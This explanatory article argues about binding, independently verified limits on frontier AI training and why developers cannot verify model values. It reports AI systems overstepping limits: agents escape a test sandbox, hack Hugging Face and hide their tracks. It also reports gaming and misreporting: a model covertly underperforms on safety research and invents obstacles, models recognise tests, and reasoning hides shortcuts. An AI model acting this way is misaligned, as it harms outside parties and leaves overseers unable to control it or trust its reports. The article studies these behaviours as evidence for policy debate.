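# Binding, independently verified limits on training frontier AI systems whose values cannot be verified

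## What is a binding, independently verified limit on AI training?

A binding, independently verified limit on AI training is a rule in law or treaty that forbids developers from training AI systems beyond an agreed point and gives outsiders the means to check compliance. Most proposals apply it to frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability so far. Supporters argue that nobody, including the developers, can yet establish what goals and dispositions such a system has, and that building more capable ones is unsafe until somebody can. As of early December 2026, no country appears to have such a limit in force, though legislators and researchers have drafted several.

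### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on internal numbers called weights. It has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Engineers write a program to adjust the weights instead of choosing them directly. The program changes them a little at a time until the model's output scores better on some measure. This computation is called training.

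Training has two stages. In pretraining, the program works through an enormous data set, mostly text, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic capabilities. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using smaller, more selective material, such as good answers to imitate, ratings of the model's own answers, or programming problems that a computer can mark. This turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent, and developers do most of their work on the model's behavior at this stage. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference, which also needs chips but doesn't change the weights.

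Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they take. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Ordinary processors are far too slow for training runs this large, so developers use AI chips, which do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform up to roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Computing capacity is now often measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

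The total computation for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026, probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips at a single Texas data centre larger than Central Park. If the run had used 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of top speed for five months, or about 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's chips were probably faster than H100s, so this example only illustrates the calculation. A single H100 would need about 40,000 years to do the same computation, so a developer who wants the result within months has to run a very large number of chips at once, in buildings that outsiders can see.

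### What "values" means for an AI system

The values of an AI system are the goals and dispositions that govern what it does, including when nobody is testing it. Using the word doesn't imply that the system has feelings or beliefs. In this sense, a chess program values its queen more than a pawn because it will give up the pawn to keep the queen.

A frontier system's priorities are harder to identify because no engineer wrote them down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* relays OpenAI's account of a case from 2026. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them a pre-release model with reduced refusals, on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The models exploited an unknown flaw in a piece of network software, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, where solutions to the benchmark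 might be. OpenAI learned from watching the models that, for them, finding a solution outweighed staying inside the test environment.

Alignment is the match between a system's values and what its developers or the public intend. A system has unverified values when nobody can establish what they are with the confidence the stakes require. Such a system may be well aligned, but its developer cannot show it. Scher and colleagues, who expect alignment to prove very hard, write that no one can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They add that no one can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal.

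### Binding, independently verified, and about training

Each part of the phrase "binding, independently verified limit" excludes something that people often take for a limit. A November 2026 announcement by Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, is a useful test case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement.

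A limit is binding when a law or treaty sets it, a breach has consequences, and the developer cannot waive it. Anthropic's delay meets none of these conditions. The company chose the length and decides when the delay ends; according to UA.News, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Adding signatories does not make a voluntary pledge binding. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on safety controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

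Passing a law is not enough either if nobody can tell when someone has broken it. On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban superintelligence, which in most of this debate means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ordinance allows fines of up to $2,500 a day. Its sponsor, Dave Rollo, told Indiana Public Media that the city cannot currently enforce it because experts disagree on where the threshold lies (*Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). In the same report, Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to a ban on drugs that are "too strong", with no way to know which those are. Rollo answered that hundreds of such ordinances would push higher levels of government to act.

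Independent verification means that somebody outside the company establishes from evidence, rather than from the company's word, that it has kept to the limit. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* applies this test to Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The post concedes that some date probably did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the company's own report more believable, but it is weaker evidence than an outside check. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could in principle confirm such a date. Anthropic has begun to host such evaluators, according to Amodei's essay announcing the delay.

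The last part of the phrase means that the limit applies to training, before the new capability exists. Many AI rules apply to release or use, and so take effect only once the model exists. By then a thief could copy the weights, or the developer could use the model internally. Among internal uses, supporters of limits worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Anthropic's delay meets this part of the definition, though only narrowly, because it holds back the pretraining of one model while smaller-scale research continues. Bloomington's ordinance does not meet it, because the wording in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) covers distributing and deploying superintelligence within the city. A company could train one just outside the city without breaking the ordinance.

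A limit on training also needs a threshold that determines when it applies. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which the limit applies. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers the limit, regardless of how much computation was used to reach it.

### Checking values and checking compliance

In this debate, "verification" can mean two things. The first is establishing what an AI system values. This would require a method that gives good grounds for predicting how a finished model will behave in untested situations, including ones where it could do lasting harm. No developer has such a method. The second is compliance verification, which means finding out whether a company or state has kept to a limit.

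Outsiders can verify compliance through physical checks, such as counting chips, inspecting the buildings that house them and measuring the power they draw. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Fithian adds that the chips leave a long paper trail, since a business that spends millions on hardware has good reason to declare it to the tax authorities. He also says that the tools for checking what the chips are computing are still being developed and will take time to become reliable. A count of known chips also misses hidden chips outside any monitoring arrangement.

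Most proposals call for checking compliance because a system's values cannot be verified. If nobody can establish the values of a more capable system, the cautious course is to stop capability from rising. But capability is hard to know before training ends, so the proposals limit computation, which can be measured in advance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) describes computation as a proxy for what a model can do. Computation also requires chips, which inspectors can find.

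An inspector who confirmed that every data centre in a country had kept to its computing cap would learn nothing about the values of the models trained there, so a developer could comply fully and still own a badly misaligned system. The same cap also allows more capable systems over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, as Miotti and Scher et al. both acknowledge. At best, a verified limit delays more capable systems while researchers look for a way to verify values directly.

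It may also make an agreement possible. The US and Chinese governments do not trust each other, and each would want proof that the other had stopped. Fithian points out that the party under inspection also benefits, because it is hard to make a deal if you cannot prove to the other side that you are keeping it.

### From the 2023 open letter to the debate of 2026

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs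 did not act quickly. The web version of the letter lists 31,810 signatures.

The letter named no inspector and no unit of measurement, and no moratorium followed it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* says that other research, and the use of systems already on the market, could continue. It describes the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", whereas the letter's wording was "more powerful". "Larger" suggests a compute threshold and "more powerful" suggests a capability threshold, and a law would have to choose between them.

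In November 2023 Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a draft treaty centred on a global compute cap. It was one of the first of its kind, though Miotti cites a treaty proposal and a plan for a compute-based moratorium from earlier that year. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a longer draft in which the United States and China lead a coalition that caps training, tracks chips and restricts some research, potentially for decades. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but said that the political will did not exist. In a statement it dates to September 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

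In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and some signatories doubted that slowing down would help at all, according to The Decoder. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to pause advanced AI as well, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Their pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and last until a federal review process was working (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). In October, more than two dozen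 academics suggested building a ten-year pause into the hardware by replacing today's AI chips with ones that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones.

People who agree that AI development is moving too fast still disagree about whether to stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to slow frontier AI development, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and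 use the time to negotiate an international deal. Much of their disagreement comes from how soon each expects researchers to learn to align a superintelligent system with high confidence.

None of these proposals is law. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reported in November 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes both frontier safety rules and superintelligence bans as proposals whose scope and timing remain uncertain under divided government. Sanders and Casar's bills are in committee. The newest proposal to cover training itself is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to address the pace of development directly. The draft would let a federal body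 limit how fast companies increase AI capabilities, or the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

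## Why can developers not show what their systems value?

Developers have three kinds of evidence about a model's values: its behavior in tests, the reasoning it writes down while it works, and the patterns of activity inside the network. All three have exposed problems, but none establishes what a model values. Tests and written reasoning also became harder to rely on during 2026 as models grew more capable.

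### Behaviour in tests

The most direct way to study a model's dispositions is to put it in a situation and see what it does. A tester might set an impossible programming task and check whether the model fakes a result, or leave a password within reach and check whether the model uses it without permission. If the model misbehaves, the tester learns that it can. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because different goals can produce it.

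*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers trained a program to play a video game by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. As long as the coin stayed in its usual place, nobody could have told by watching the program play whether its goal was to get the coin or to run right. Testers of a frontier model face the same difficulty, but they also have to guess which feature of the situation to change to tell the possible goals apart.

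Results can also depend heavily on the scenario. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its permitted target. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never went outside it, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without safeguards, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a similar test in simulated networks and got the opposite ranking. Astra completed an attack on simulated outside software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports. Astra's figure fell substantially when the testers wrote that anything not listed was out of bounds. Astra may therefore obey explicit limits better than Sol but overstep vague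 ones more often, or the tests may differ in some other important way. Neither score is a general measure of how well Astra respects boundaries.

Alarming results need the same care. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that many come from staged conditions. Researchers give a model a goal and access to sensitive information, then add a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. A bad result shows what the model may do in those conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

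### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the model passes every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which is about 3 in 10,000 for this developer.

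A widely used model might run a million times a day. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, it would fail 300 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and ruling out more than one a year would take more than a billion.

A developer can tolerate 300 failures a day if they are rude answers, but not if they are attempts to break into another company's servers. Measured rates of milder misbehaviour are still well above zero. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports cheating rates from the testing company Gray Swan of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These rates are far lower than those for earlier models, but even at 0.8 per cent, a model would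 cheat on about 8,000 of every million comparable tasks.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of 50 scenarios contain much less information than 10,000 separate scenarios. Real use also produces situations that testers did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that the company gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring.

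### When the model recognises the test

Even with perfect sampling, the bound describes the model's behaviour in tests. It applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might not.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Later that year Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked unprompted that it might be in a test. The figure is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

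Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more of these signs than in GPT-6 Astra, which the newsletter Transformer had already described as remarkably aware of being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, also recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, though how much this affects its test results is unclear.

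A simple extension of the calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and never mistakes ordinary use for one. Then only the tests it fails to recognise provide any evidence about ordinary use. If r is the share of tests it recognises, the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use becomes 3/(n(1 − r)). For 10,000 clean tests, this gives:

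| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound on failure rate in ordinary use | Failures this allows in a million daily runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 50 per cent | 6 in 10,000 | 600 |
| 90 per cent | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99 per cent | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| All | No bound | No bound |

A model that recognises a test may behave as it would anywhere else, or it may behave well only because it is being tested. The test results look the same either way, so more tests of the same kind don't help developers tell which is true.

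Training can produce a model that breaks safety rules when it is unlikely to be caught, even if nobody intends this. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that gains reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases the agent's expected reward whenever the extra reward is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a violation earns 10 extra points, the penalty is 100 points and the monitor catches one violation in 20, the expected penalty is only 5 points, and training will tend to reinforce the violation. A larger penalty or a better monitor can remove this incentive, but more training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. Baum argues that separate alignment training may not fix the problem, because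 an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. The argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often real models end up this way.

A study from September 2025 shows how hard it is to determine a model's values by experiment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained models not to withhold or distort information that mattered to their task. In one model, such covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But part of the drop may have come from the model recognising the tests more often rather than from a change in its dispositions, and the researchers could not fully separate the two.

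### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test, is the best-documented case so far of frontier models doing serious, unauthorised harm outside a developer's systems. Its scale became clear only afterwards. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model running in its own closed environment, had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). They also entered OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

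OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the company's technical report. The company had earlier chances to discover it. Jackson and Ford write that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, but the company did not trace this activity to its source.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributed the incident to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy with their evals" in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. This explanation has some merit, because the evaluation told the models to pursue complex attacks and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. A model that hacks when asked to is not obviously misaligned. But nobody asked these agents to attack an outside company,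 and they tried to cover their tracks, according to Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

The agents in this incident treated the evaluation as something to beat and behaved worse as a result, which complicates the worry that models will behave well whenever they recognise a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend, and to difficult tasks that offered no safe way to give up. If those explanations are right, the failure came partly from what training had rewarded, and a test without such tasks would have missed it.

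An outside team later examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining events between 26 June and 13 July. Investigations like this can establish what particular agents did and, to some extent, why, but they give much less basis for predicting what the next model will do.

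### Written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text has been among developers' most useful sources of evidence because it can reveal an intention that the final answer does not. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes a frontier model that often stated in plain language how it planned to subvert a task. A second, ordinary model was very effective at catching this cheating by reading the chain of thought. The paper left open whether the chain of thought captures everything significant in the process that produces an answer.

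A monitor can catch only what a model writes down, so OpenAI measures how well a model can change its written reasoning on request. A model with a high score could leave out incriminating steps. Across more than 13,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). Financial Express reports scores of 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, both earlier models. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra acted without writing any reasoning.

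In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show that Astra can hide its reasoning, but not whether it does so without being told to. The company found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as Sol. But some of these reassuring results depend on the same monitoring that Astra is better able to evade, which makes them harder to interpret.

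A training accident at Google showed how written reasoning can lose its value as evidence even when nobody tells a model to hide anything. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

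Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts, about 11 of them silent. If the signs in the solutions track the true number, it ended with about 126 shortcuts, about 46 of them silent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In the comparison run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant once the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, which makes the explanation more convincing. The original run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google now avoids using its reasoning monitors as a training signal, which removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning. Less direct pressure may remain, because training that rewards a model's actions also affects the reasoning that leads to them.

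### Covert underperformance on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which bears on both tests and written reasoning. Some OpenAI researchers had noticed in August that Astra was oddly unhelpful with safety work. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

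To test whether this was a real pattern, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the code in each pair was technically identical and only the names, comments and documentation differed. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable. OpenAI then scored the results against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the items under the capabilities framing and about 10 per cent under the safety framing, which is roughly 40 per cent fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

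OpenAI next checked how much of the gap it could have detected from what Astra wrote. The gap fell from 6 percentage points to 5 when the researchers left out the runs in which Astra openly refused, and only to 4.7 when they left out those in which its reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when they also removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The doubts are therefore associated with the poorer work, though this kind of filtering can't show that they caused it. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

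In daily use, Astra also sometimes decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user. It did so in 0.25 per cent of employees' requests about safety and alignment, compared with 0.11 per cent of requests about capabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's warning that this may be an undercount, since the experiment had shown that Astra could underperform without writing down a decision to do so.

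The simplest explanation is benign. Astra may have learned too broad an aversion to anything that looks harmful, and safety research often involves work that does, such as training a model to evade monitors. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, although it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the model's reasoning. It also could not find the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. One of the automated graders used there sometimes scored quiet underperformance above both open refusal and full effort, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was responsible.

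The study shows that a behavioural test can clearly measure a particular difference through a matched comparison. But researchers had to suspect the difference before they could test for it, and they suspected it because colleagues were getting stuck. Even with full access to the model, its training history and its written reasoning, the developer could not say for certain why its system behaved as it did.

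### Inspecting the internals

If a model can recognise tests and edit its reasoning, developers can try looking inside it instead. Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, and try to work out what they represent. One common tool is a probe, a simple statistical detector. Researchers train it on activations from cases where a concept is present and cases where it is absent, so that it learns to tell them apart. They can then look for the concept in new cases, or strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

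This can reveal things that the other evidence misses. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the activations associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The rates stayed low, but the increase is direct evidence that recognising a test had been improving the model's behaviour. The writer akulakov relays a 2026 finding about another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Activity that researchers associate with "desperation" rose before the model cheated on a task and fell once the cheating worked. A signal that rises before cheating could serve as a warning, whether or not the label is apt.

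Alignment audits combine these tools with tests and written reasoning. To check that an audit works, researchers can train a model with a known flaw, often called a model organism, and ask a team that doesn't know the flaw to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that grade AI answers. Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. So such access can make a large difference, including for outside assessors.

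In that experiment, though, a hidden objective existed and somebody knew what it was, whereas auditors of a new frontier model have no known answer to check their findings against. Researchers train a probe on examples of a particular concept, so they can't build one for a disposition that nobody has thought of. A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanied the concept in the examples, and stop working when the two no longer occur together. Nor does a list of the concepts active at one moment establish what the model would do across all the situations it might meet. Researchers can currently use interpretability to support or undermine a specific explanation of a specific behaviour, but not yet to certify that a model has no dangerous dispositions.

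In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI writes that the findings on written reasoning show the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning. The company is investigating monitoring based on activations.

### Knowing enough for the present level of capability

Developers argue that they know enough for the models they have, but they don't usually claim to have verified those models' values. In a pilot risk report, for example, Anthropic (2025) argues that its model had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks and, separately, that it lacked consistent dangerous goals. For both claims, Anthropic considers whether the model could have significantly distorted the findings through deception. The evidence includes an alignment audit, trials with model organisms and the model's limited capacity for subtle reasoning about evaluations.

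This is a sensible way to reason under uncertainty. If a model is too weak to keep up a deception, developers can trust its good behaviour in tests without fully understanding its goals. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, because it relies on what they cannot do. A developer could have made it quite easily for a model that altered its reasoning on request 1.7 per cent of the time, but it is much harder to make when the figure is 60.9 per cent.

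Assessments have also become broader. Google's 217-page report on Argon adds new assessments of the model's alignment and of the risk of losing control of it. Developers have also begun to test one another's models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on such an exercise with OpenAI and wrote that no single team could explore all the useful tests. Broader testing by more people will find more problems, but solving more problems doesn't show how many remain.

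OpenAI also argues from experience that limited use reveals failures that laboratory tests miss, and that the developer can correct them before giving the model more freedom. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, tightened its security and strengthened its alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements. On this view, evidence about a model's values has to grow with its capability but does not need to be complete at any stage.

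That works only if developers notice failures in time and the failures are small enough to recover from. The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI found the causes of several problems and improved its models' test results, and Hugging Face survived the attack. But OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach, and it discovered Astra's underperformance through frustrated researchers after its monitors had missed it. According to Bensinger, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment."

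## Do unverified values justify limiting training itself?

Not knowing what an AI system values is a reason to limit training only if several other things are also true. The full argument has six premises:

1. Nobody can verify the values of frontier systems.
2. A capable enough system with bad values could do irreversible harm.
3. The harm could come before release, through internal use or theft, so rules on release act too late.
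4. Developers will not hold back for long enough voluntarily.
5. The time that a limit gains would reduce the risk.
6. The reduction in risk is worth the benefits delayed.

The first four premises support a case-by-case gate, under which a developer has to satisfy an outside assessor before training each more capable model. But a gate works only if the assessor can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which requires values to be at least partly verifiable. A slower pace for everyone also needs the fifth and sixth premises, because slowing a project that nobody has found dangerous makes sense only if the extra time lowers the risk enough to justify the delay. A full halt needs strong versions of all six. Its supporters have to hold that nobody can tell which model will be the dangerous one, that safety research can advance without more capable models, and that it is worth postponing the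 benefits for years or decades.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept the strong versions and want a halt, while Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts milder ones and wants to slow down. Those who want development to continue mostly doubt that AI could do irreversible harm, or that a limit would prevent it.

### Careful building and irreversible harm

Developers cannot yet verify their models' values, but they may not need to if careful work can make the risk small. In his November essay, Amodei argues that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #188*, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also sees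 safety as an engineering problem and expects AI companies to solve it.

Being careful probably lowers the risk, but a developer has no reliable way to tell whether it has been careful enough. Zvi objects that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would realise that it could not. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it reached that conclusion, but this depends on the company's ability to recognise the danger.

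Bad values matter most in a system that can act on them. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the harms people could cause with AI, such as cyberattacks or new biological weapons. They worry more about a system capable of permanently disempowering humanity. It might do this deliberately, to stop people from building rival systems, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

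The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that more capable agents with the same dispositions could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November the AI researcher Paul Christiano went further and spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover" over a similar period. Zvi relays this forecast in *AI #194* but warns readers not to treat such predictions as certain.

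Some sceptics reject the premise that AI could threaten humanity. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that AI amounts to statistical models and simulations. According to a critic, Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, he expected only incremental progress and no threat to humanity's existence, and thought regulation would do more harm than good. The forecast of slow progress has held up poorly. In four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

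Fast progress doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely, though. The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence that badly behaved agents can do real harm, but people could recover from a botnet, even a very expensive one. The case for irreversible harm depends on expert opinion and on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. These figures show that worry is common among people who know the field, but nobody has a record of past cases to check them against.

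### Harm before release

A dangerous model can do harm before release, so checking the finished product is not enough. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule on release would not have stopped them. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. Preventing the model from being trained avoids the need for those measures.

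A government could instead restrict how developers use a new model internally. Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The company could still train the model and would have some time to study it before using it for AI research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period.

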